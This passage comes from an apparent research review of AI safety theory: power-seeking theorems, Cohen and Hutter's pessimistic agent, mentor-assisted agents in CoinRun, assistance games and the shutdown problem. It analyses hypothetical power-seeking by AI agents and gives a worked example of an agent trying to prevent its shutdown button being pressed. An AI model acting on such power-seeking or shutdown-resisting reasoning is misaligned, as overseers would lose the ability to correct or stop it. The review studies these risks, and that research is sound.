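Thorstad objects more broadly that people are too quick to infer from power's usefulness for many goals that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporting a warning of catastrophe would require showing that agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove a result about keeping options open, but they only conjecture that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

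He also questions whether shuffled values are relevant to any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Most shuffles of these four numbers favour a crime, but he could not easily have ended up with the shuffled values, so they do not show that he is lucky not to be a criminal. The same might be true of an agent with some capacity to learn values that is trained in a reasonable environment.

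This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the count alone. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it, because their goal set excludes values that conflict with the agent's behaviour in training. But their answer depends on their assumption that the choice among the rest is random, which Thorstad denies.

His positive evidence is weaker. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an obviously bad plan when someone describes it, but it is little evidence of what a model does after training has rewarded bad behaviour. In the feedback experiments of Williams and colleagues, a safety-trained model learned to encourage drug use when simulated users approved.

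### How far ignorance about goals can take us

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and defends a more modest claim. He criticises the existing theorems for assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards in particular kinds of environment. In his own model, an agent makes a finite series of choices, some with uncertain results, and arrives at one of a fixed set of outcomes. It maximises the expected value, or utility, of that outcome. Because the agent's utilities are unknown to us, Tarsney treats every way of shuffling them among the outcomes as equally likely.

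Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one choice makes available every distribution that another does, and some others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the first. If the first choice extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and will accept some risk to get it. This supports the claim that survival is useful for most goals, provided that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

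Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, however, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all of them. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the others has a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

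An agent that is happy with every outcome but one values the veto at 1 and the boost at 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and does not care about the rest values the veto at 1/3 and the boost at 1/2. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes does not change either agent's preference between the two options, so it cannot settle which option gives more power. If each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both options are worth 0.6 on average. POWER avoids this problem only because the modeller must first choose a distribution of goals.

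Tarsney also points out that one agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would agree to any request, they all have complete power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way are more likely to have to take power from one another, but he leaves the exact conditions to future work.

The incompleteness matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly complete control, because that position is better than almost any alternative for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an agent with vastly superhuman abilities than about one among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want. The small grids cannot show which of these situations real agents will face. Tarsney does not claim that real agents'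 goals will be close to random, and he says it is unclear how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of these agents.

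## The pessimistic agent: implementing an agent that cannot be computed

The power-seeking theorems predict what agents with unknown goals would do. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) instead designed an agent and proved that it would probably never cause an event that had not happened before, even if its designers could not list the disasters they wanted it to avoid. Nobody can run this agent outside very simple environments. A team of five later built a computable surrogate for the idealised agent and tested it on a small grid.

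### An agent that plans for the worst

The agent starts with a list of world-models. Given the history so far and the agent's next action, each model assigns a probability to every possible observation and reward. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. Every model starts with a positive weight, and after each step the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain weight.

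To choose an action, the agent takes models in order of weight until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of these models:

π* = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν) ]

Here M(β) is the set of models the agent has taken, and V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

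Suppose the agent can reach a goal by a ledge or by a longer path. In a model with weight 0.85, the ledge holds and is worth 0.9. In a model with weight 0.15, it collapses and is worth 0. The path is worth 0.6 in both. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first model and takes the ledge. With β = 0.9, it must also consider the second model, so it takes the path.

An agent this cautious would explore very little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also keeps a weighted list of models of the mentor's policy. At each step it decides whether to ask for help:

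1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current weights.
2. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
3. It lets the mentor choose the action if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

The margin might be uniform between 0 and 2. If the sampled mentor would achieve 0.8 and the agent's own worst case is 0.6, the agent asks 10% of the time.

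### What Cohen and Hutter proved

The proofs assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of world-models and that the mentor's true policy is on its list of mentor policies. They also assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some small positive number, so it can consider a reward of zero but never receives one. Unlike the theorem on interruptible Q-learning, they do not require a finite set of states or that the agent can recover from every mistake.

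Two of the results concern performance. With probability 1, as time goes to infinity, the value of the agent's own policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help goes to zero. Neither result gives a rate, so the agent might need help for a very long time.

The safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime. Let E be any event that a program could recognise from the history within a certain limit on time and memory, and suppose the agent's list contains every world-model within a corresponding limit. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is then at most

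δ = (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c depends on E. Nobody has to write E down or even think of it.

The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true environment, which behaves like the original until E happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Until E happens, the twin and the true model make identical predictions, so no evidence can reduce c, the twin's weight relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set of models the agent considers. Any action that causes E has a value of zero in the twin, so the agent prefers another action or, if every action has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor.

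The required β can be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone for a while can make w quite large, but this does not increase c. If w is close to 1 and the twin is a million times less probable than the truth, keeping δ to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Such an agent must take seriously a huge number of unlikely ways an action could end badly, until experience rules them out.

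A corollary is that, for an event E of this kind, the pessimistic agent probably never values any plan involving E above zero, so causing E is not useful to it as a means to anything else. This bears on instrumental convergence, because such an agent would have no reason to seize power in an unprecedented way.

The agent would still behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth 1/2. However close β is to 1, the agent learns to favour heads. An observer looking for a bias will eventually become 99% sure there is one, although this would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. The safety theorem allows this because the mentor can happen to make the choice that finally convinces the observer. Designers therefore have to trust the mentor even in situations the mentor would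 rarely have reached alone.

### Why nobody can run it

With the broadest list of models, the agent would have to weigh infinitely many programs against its entire history. Cohen and Hutter describe an algorithm that finds the heaviest models to sufficient precision, but the agent must then consider every possible future up to some horizon to plan. With γ = 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even with only four actions, two observations and two rewards, each step can go 16 ways, so there are 16⁴⁴, or about 10⁵³, possible futures.

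The planning algorithm also differs slightly from the agent in the theorems. It takes the minimum over models again at each step, so the imagined worst case can switch from one model to another partway through, whereas the formal definition requires a single model for the whole future. The algorithm is therefore at least as cautious as the defined agent, and sometimes more so.

A programmer could make the calculation feasible by listing only a few models of a small grid. But the theorem is interesting mainly because the designers do not need to foresee what might go wrong, and a short list written by hand removes most of that advantage.

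### Acting on a low quantile

Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke built their surrogate in 2021 at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, with Cohen as their adviser. They dropped the world-models and adapted Q-learning. Their algorithm, DistQL, keeps a distribution over the possible Q-values for each state and action instead of a single number. It chooses actions by a quantile of that distribution that is always below the median.

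In the choice between the ledge and the path, the ledge's Q-value is 0.9 with probability 0.85 and 0 with probability 0.15. Its mean is 0.765, so an agent that uses the mean takes the ledge over the path, whose Q-value is 0.6. The 10% quantile is the highest value that the Q-value has at most a 10% chance of falling below. It is 0 for the ledge and 0.6 for the path, so DistQL would take the path. The ledge's 20% quantile is 0.9, so at that quantile DistQL would take the ledge.

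In this example, the 10% and 20% quantiles give the same choices as β = 0.9 and β = 0.8. With more models, the two rules can differ. Suppose there are 50 models with equal weights of 2%, and each predicts that a different action is fatal. With β = 0.9, the idealised agent considers 46 of the models and rules out 46 actions. At the 10% quantile, all 50 actions look safe because each has only a 2% probability of being fatal. A quantile is unaffected by any danger less likely than its threshold, whereas the idealised agent treats a danger as certain if any model in its set predicts it.

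The spread of the distribution also has to represent the agent's uncertainty about the average payoff rather than the randomness of individual payoffs. If the idealised agent is sure that a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, it values the gamble at 0.5 and prefers it to a certain 0.4. An agent that used the 10% quantile of individual payoffs would value the gamble at 0 however often it had seen it. AI Safety Camp's summary describes a distribution over Q-values, which are already averages, so the intended uncertainty is about the average and should shrink with experience. But a learning algorithm receives individual payoffs, and has to work out how much of their variation is due to chance and how much to its own ignorance.

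### The cliff experiment

The team tested DistQL on a grid with random rewards, random variation in where each move led, and cliffs around the edge. An agent that stepped over a cliff received zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but safely. According to the camp's summary, the agent eventually stopped asking for help, did better than the mentor, and never fell off.

These behaviours match the three theorems, but a much simpler agent might have shown them too. Cohen and Hutter suggest that, for a weak agent in a simple environment, it may be enough to take only actions that the mentor has already taken from the same state. A safe, random mentor on a grid eventually demonstrates every safe move in every cell. An agent that learned the best of these moves would avoid the cliff, outperform the mentor and stop needing help, without using quantiles. The summary reports no comparison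 with such an agent, or with a version of DistQL that used the mean instead of a quantile.

Doing better than a random mentor is also easy. A skilled mentor who always made the same move in each cell would have been a harder test, because the agent would have seen few alternatives and had to match a much better performance.

The safety test used a cliff whose true reward was zero, so the environment already gave the agent a reason to avoid it. The theorem covers events that the true environment rewards. A better test would add a cell that gives a higher reward than any other but that the mentor never enters. An agent that acts on its average estimates might enter that cell, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent should not.

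None of Cohen and Hutter's proofs apply to DistQL, since it has no world-models and therefore no twin. A table can provide a partial replacement if every entry starts with a low quantile of zero and changes only when somebody tries that move. The agent will then avoid an untried move as long as it has a better option or can ask for help. This protects against a new move in a particular cell, but not against an event that depends on the history, such as crossing a weak bridge for the hundredth time. The performance results might hold for DistQL on a finite grid if its distributions narrowed around the correct values, but that would need its own proof.

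So the experiment shows that one simple learner can combine these three behaviours, but it provides very little evidence about the original agent. Similarly, if DistQL had fallen from the cliff, that would have suggested a fault in its initial distributions, quantile or learning rule, not in the theorems.

The team planned to test the agent next on cart-pole, a standard problem in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent would have to learn without ever dropping the pole. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the team planned to replace the table with gated linear networks, a type of neural network in which every unit makes its own prediction of the target. Updating the estimates for one action would then also change the estimates for similar actions that nobody had tried, and those actions might look safe even though they had no precedent.

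Some of the team intended to carry on after the camp, and they released their code. There appears to be no published report of cart-pole results.

### Later attempts at practical pessimism

Cohen also found it difficult to put the theory into practice. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea recorded while he was a doctoral student, he said he was stuck on pessimistic reinforcement learning. He was using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a measure of uncertainty with each estimate, and trying to make them run faster while still estimating values well, but he said "something's not working."

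In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) explains that both this agent and a pessimistic agent that imitates a demonstrator need more efficient ways to quantify uncertainty. He developed a version of Gaussian processes whose running time grows roughly as n log n for n data points, instead of n³. For a million data points, that is about 2 × 10⁷ basic operations instead of 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors. His version did significantly better than other fast methods on standard prediction tasks, which suggests that it could be a useful component, though these tasks did not involve an agent acting in an environment.

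Pessimism has also been useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past data. Smit (2021) explains that a naive agent in this setting overestimates the value of actions that its data barely cover.

A later blog post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, proposes replacing the list of models with a trained adversary. The adversary is trained to produce a single world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting the agent's experience almost as well as the best available model does. The agent trains inside this world-model. The further the adversary can depart from the best fit, the more pessimistic the agent is.

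This would avoid the infinite list, but it would no longer guarantee that the agent's set contains the twin. In the theorem, the twin is in the set by definition, whereas a trained adversary has to find it. If the adversary doesn't learn to find a plausible model in which some action ends in disaster, the agent will have no reason to avoid that action. The post includes no experiment measuring how often this happens.

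It also discusses a drawback of taking unlikely models seriously, using the example of an agent that worries that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. One remedy is to show the agent that ferry trips turn out fine. Another is to make it pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. The second is probably more practical, but designers must decide in advance what the agent should worry about.

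### Asking for help in theory

Other researchers have kept the mentor and looked for different ways for the agent to decide when to ask for help. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, illustrates why some help is necessary. An agent faces two unlabelled actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 forever and the other 0 forever. It cannot find out which is which without risking a permanent mistake, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further information.

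Cohen and Hutter say that such traps rule out bounds on an agent's losses in general environments. They also cite Vanessa Kosoy's earlier bound for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one. Plaut and colleagues (2025) obtained a bound by assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably as the similarity decreases. They call this local generalisation. Their agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, and asks for help when the current state is too different from any it has experienced.

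Plaut and colleagues proved that both the number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. Cohen and Hutter's theorems give no such rate. To prove their result, Plaut and colleagues assume a Markov decision process and an agent that can measure the similarity between states perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. He does not intend the algorithm for practical use either.

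Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the mentor. Their agent can either follow a policy learned in training or abstain for a reward of 0, and if it abstains it does not learn what reward the policy would have earned. The policy works well in familiar states, and its reward can change only gradually as states become less familiar. If the reward is 1 in a fully familiar state and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance from it, the policy earns at least 0 up to a distance of 0.5 and at least -1 at a distance of 1. The agent can therefore try gradually less familiar states with limited losses. The proof also assumes that states arrive independently of one another, which is rarely true when an agent's actions affect what happens next.

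### Asking for help in CoinRun

Experiments with neural networks have been less encouraging, largely because the agents did not recognise when they needed help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the moved coin. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, served as the mentor. The first agent could ask the mentor for an action whenever some measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold.

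Over 1,000 levels, asking for help always raised the agent's score. But the five measures based on the agent's action probabilities mostly led it to ask at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of them, and about as well as the best method for detecting unusual observations.

To see how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when to hand over control. The first received the screen image as input. It handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second received only the original agent's internal features. It handed over control 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, and it seemed to respond mainly to ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the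 agent's internal features did not represent the coin. If they are right, no measure computed from those features could have detected that the coin had moved.

With a high enough β, the pessimistic agent would keep both hypotheses, that reward comes from the coin and that it comes from the wall. When the coin and the wall are in different places and the agent can reach only one of them, every plan would earn no reward under at least one hypothesis, so the agent asks for help. The neural network has no such list of hypotheses, and a surrogate for pessimism would have to supply an equivalent.

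In newer CoinRun experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple methods worked best. One asks when the agent's most likely action has a low probability, and the other asks with a fixed probability at every step. More complex detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

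Asking with a fixed probability works because a stuck agent gets more chances to ask. With a 1% chance per step, an agent that finishes a level in 30 steps has a 26% chance of asking at least once, and one still wandering after 500 steps has almost certainly asked. Plaut notes that this succeeds only because walking to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, help would often come too late, and he suggests changing the game this way as a further test.

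Language models may give more useful signs of uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was correct. This held even for chat-tuned models, although those probabilities don't match how often their answers are correct.

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) then told 12 models to abandon a task whenever they could not rule out harmful consequences or lacked the information to act safely. Another language model judged the results on 144 simulated tasks. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Some of the gain may have come just from mentioning safety in the instructions. Plaut says the group plans to check this with a prompt that asks for caution but does not mention quitting.

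## Assistance games: from a general theory to a bandit

In the experiments on asking for help, the mentor already knew how to act well, and the agent only had to notice when it needed the mentor. An assistance game models a closer partnership, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. Lawrence Chan later extended this model to humans who are still learning what they like. This change made the game very hard to solve, and the published experiments were much narrower than the theory he began with.

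### Teaching with paperclips and staples

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents the human's goal with a parameter θ. The human sees θ at the start, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and they share a reward function. Since the robot does well only if the human gets what they want, it has a reason to learn from the human, and the human has a reason to teach it.

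In one example, the human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

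The two choices are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the human should make one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes the human is maximising immediate reward will therefore misread a human who is trying to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated this kind of teaching on a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot inferred the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek and share information without a programmer specifying how.

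Finding the best pair of policies is hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem can be reduced to a partially observed Markov decision process whose number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The robot needs to track only the current state and its own belief about θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation required by an exponential factor. Their method relies on the human knowing everything relevant, including θ.

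### A belief about a belief

In June 2017, Chan began an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), Chan recalls that Hadfield-Menell suggested the project. They found it odd to assume that people know their own reward function, since people can't easily predict whether they will like durian or cilantro before tasting it. In their version, the human learns about the reward only by receiving it. Chan took less than a week to write down the new game, which was then called cooperative reinforcement learning.

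A multi-armed bandit shows why the experiments took longer. It is a repeated choice among options, called arms, that give random rewards with unknown averages. In one example, there are two arms, each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and each arm's probability of giving 1 is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In each round, the human suggests an arm and the robot pulls that arm or the other one. Only the human sees the reward.

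After the robot has pulled each arm once, the human has seen one of four pairs of results, each with probability 1/4. Suppose the human always suggests the arm with the better average so far and picks at random if they are tied. If the human now suggests arm 1, the robot can rule out the case where only arm 2 paid. The probability that only arm 1 paid rises to 1/2, and the probability of each of the two ties stays at 1/4. The robot has learned something about the human's current beliefs about the arms, which may be wrong.

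If only the number of payouts from each arm matters to the human, then after three pulls of each arm there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible states of the human's knowledge. After ten pulls of each there are 121. With four arms and twelve pulls of each, there are 13⁴ = 28,561, and the robot has to assign a probability to each. If the order of the payouts also affects the human's behaviour, there are 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible histories of those 48 pulls.

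In the original game, the list of possibilities for θ never grows. For example, if each of two arms is either good or bad, the robot has four possibilities to consider in every round. Chan writes that the standard solvers of the time, which tracked the belief explicitly, scaled very poorly as beliefs became more complicated.

### A recurrent network and a solver to check it

As with the pessimistic agent, the experimenters therefore ran a surrogate, a recurrent neural network trained with PPO. Such a network carries a memory from one step to the next. In each round it received the last arm pulled and the human's latest suggestion, and it output a probability for pulling each arm. The experimenters didn't specify how it should represent the human's beliefs, so it had to learn what to keep in memory to choose well.

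The humans were simple bandit strategies written as programs. Because the whole game ran in simulation, the training algorithm could use the payouts to improve the network even though the network never received them as input. Training for the published experiments used 100 batches of 5,000 games.

A trained policy of this kind may fail to help because no robot could help that human, or because training missed a policy that would. As in the gridworlds, one can find out which in a small environment by calculating the best possible policy, here with an exact solver for partially observed problems.

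In autumn 2017, Chan wrote a standard solver and ran it for hours, confirming that the PPO policies were optimal in some of the environments. This check gives some confidence in the training method, but it is feasible only where the network is least needed. The published paper left these results out. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, the second part of the post-mortem, Chan says he wishes it had included more of them, because readers cannot tell whether the learned policies are optimal.

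### Nineteen months

By the end of August 2017, the method worked on bandits with five simulated humans. Chan then returned to his undergraduate degree and had much less time. He added some small gridworlds, and in November the team decided to submit to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. He ran many of the experiments outside the bandit setting close to the January deadline and left much of the writing to the last two or three days.

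ICML rejected the paper in April 2018. The reviewers objected that the framework was general but most of the experiments were on bandits. They also asked what the takeaways were and whether any theorems supported them. Many wrongly thought that PPO was finding the human's policy rather than the robot's.

Chan resumed serious work in August, by then as a graduate student. The team dropped everything except the bandits, which made it much easier to prove theorems, and changed the title to match. They missed the deadline for another machine learning conference, ICLR, and submitted to HRI 2019, a smaller conference on human-robot interaction, which accepted the paper. It appeared online in January 2019, 19 months after the project began. Chan considers this timeline typical for a summer project that an undergraduate does not write up during or straight after the internship.

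### The theorems

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) measures performance by regret, the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. The first case is a human who already knows the arms but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can pull the arm the human has suggested most often, and its total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. For example, if the best arm is better by 0.5 and the human suggests it 90% of the time, the paper's bound gives a total regret of at most 1.25. In an ordinary bandit, where the player must learn from payouts, regret keeps growing at least logarithmically.

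The same robot can fail with a human who is still learning. Suppose one arm is known to give an average reward of 0.5, and the other, which the human has never tried, gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The human tries the second arm once and, with probability 0.2, gets nothing. The human then suggests the first arm, and a robot that follows the most common suggestion (or the latest, in a tie) pulls it forever. The pair never learn that the second arm is better, and they lose 0.3 per round on average.

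This human would make the same mistake alone, but a better robot could correct it. Chan and colleagues proved that if the human most often suggests the arm with the best average so far, some robot can bring the average regret per round down to zero. The robot pulls every arm infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and otherwise follows the human's most common suggestion. Because the robot explores for the human, the human's suggestions eventually become reliable.

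Another theorem concerns a human who stays with an arm after a payout of 1 and switches after a 0. Alone, this human does poorly. With two arms that pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, they spend a quarter of their time on the worse one, however long they play. But the robot can infer the last payout exactly from each suggestion, so it can use the best strategy for an ordinary bandit, and the pair can do as well as an ideal player.

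Chan and colleagues also proved that, for the robot to choose the best of N arms with an error probability of at most f, the human's suggestions must provide at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. For four arms and a 10% error rate, this lower limit is 0.8 bits. With two arms, it is never above zero, so it imposes no requirement on the suggestions.

### The experiments

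The bandit had four arms and lasted 50 rounds. Besides the stay-or-switch strategy, the simulated humans were:

- epsilon-greedy, which suggests the best arm so far but a random one 10% of the time,
- Thompson sampling, which suggests each arm as often as it is likely to be the best,
- upper credible limit, a noisy strategy that favours arms that might turn out well,
- the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless bandit with discounting.

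The table shows how total reward changed when a robot joined each human. One robot had trained with the matching simulated human, and the other with a human who already knew the arms.

| Simulated human | Robot trained for this human | Robot that assumes the human knows |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay or switch | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
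| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The results are consistent with the theory that a robot should take the human's learning into account. Ignoring that learning was worse than offering no help in four of the five cases. But a robot also needs a fairly good idea of how the human learns. The robot trained for the Gittins human, for instance, left the stay-or-switch human worse off by 2.21.

The theorem about the stay-or-switch human is a partial check on the training. With help, that human's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect optimisation. The Gittins row shows the same problem more clearly. A robot that copied every suggestion would have left the reward unchanged, so a policy that lowers it by 0.71 cannot be optimal.

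Strategies whose first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm also tended to have lower regret with help (correlation −0.82). Most of the strategies compared were variants of epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling, so they are not independent evidence.

In another version of the game, the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. It learned to try the arms evenly at first, then watch what the human chose, and finally pull the arm the human seemed to prefer. The robot started by trying the arms evenly only when it had trained with a human who was learning.

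### What the bandit left out

The narrower paper had the theorems the reviewers had asked for, but their complaint about scope now applied even more, since the experiments covered only bandits. Narrowing the paper got it published, but Chan thinks it removed most of what made the original game interesting, and he worries that the setting may be "so simplified as to be uninteresting".

A bandit has no state that actions can change, so every arm stays available and the robot can let the human try anything and lose only one round's reward. The bandit experiments therefore can't address whether a robot should let someone learn from a mistake they can't undo, which it would have to decide in a richer environment.

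The narrowing did little to weaken the main theorem, however, because one example is enough to prove that a robot that ignores learning can stop a person from discovering a better option. Chan now considers this result the paper's main contribution, perhaps along with the use of deep reinforcement learning to solve the game. He finds the stay-or-switch result fairly obvious, and would have replaced most of the other theorems and some of the experiments with a simple application using data from real people. The training method needed a complete simulation of the human, so it also did not address the practical question of how to model learning in someone whose strategy is unknown.

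Chan says hardly anyone in AI safety has built on the paper. One direct extension, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), considers humans who avoid risk and lets the robot observe more about the rewards. Chan's main explanation for the lack of follow-up is that assistance games in general never caught on. By 2022 the usual method was to train a reward model on human preferences and optimise a network against it, with no human acting alongside the AI. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

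### Assistance games after the bandit

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the first part of that verdict. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

They first tried the method Chan had used, a recurrent network trained with PPO, and the assistant built about 0% of the house. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and earned a penalty, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their own algorithm trains a network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to search ahead. The resulting assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158.

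If they had stopped at PPO, the result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that helping is impossible when the goal is so uncertain. The game was too large to check this with an exact solver. A better algorithm showed that the failure came from training, but it can't show how close 27% is to the best possible result.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an assistant with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with its help than alone. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Chan's paper lacked this kind of evidence, but Laidlaw's players could see a blueprint of the finished house, so they had nothing to discover about their own goal.

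Chan's verdict has held up better for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how one might train a chatbot this way. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) states that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, because people's preferences are open-ended and change during a conversation. It proposes an extended game for such cases and reports that keeping an explicit record of the user's likely goals helped in three kinds of task. The extended game is closer to Chan's problem, although users can change their goals without learning anything about their own tastes.

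Theorists are also still working on assistance games. *Observation Interference* extends the games to worlds that the players cannot fully observe. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues describe the algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* as the first provably efficient ones for games that the same two players repeat. In their model, too, the human starts out informed and the assistant sees only the human's actions. To test Chan's original idea, an experimenter would have to give real people unfamiliar options, such as foods they had never tasted, and compare an assistant that expects them to learn what they like with one that assumes their first choices already show it.

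## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

A robot in an assistance game has a reason to let a human switch it off, because the human's attempt to do so is evidence about what the human wants. That reason disappears if training has given the robot some other goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed handling this case by training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. He and others have turned the proposal into a reward function and tried it on agents in gridworlds and on language models.

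### Why an ordinary agent interferes with the button

Thornley starts from a theorem he published in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes it using an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and that these actions lead to a press with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, the expected values of the three actions are 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so it tries to prevent a press. If the two values are swapped, it tries to cause one. The agent has no reason to interfere only if it values the two outcomes equally, and even the smallest increase in either value gives it a reason.

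The theorem does not depend on numerical values. It assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several familiar ways and that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices. It also assumes that the agent cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it got them by tampering with the button.

Thorstad doubts that the last assumption holds in the cases people worry about. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may likewise prefer not to tamper once someone has asked it to shut down, and the request is also evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley has argued that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train. Thorstad answers that designers would need such training only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore an urgent request.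 They disagree partly about how badly training might go wrong, which the theorem does not cover.

### Ranking only outcomes of the same length

Thornley's proposal instead gives up the requirement that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) call their condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. A trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

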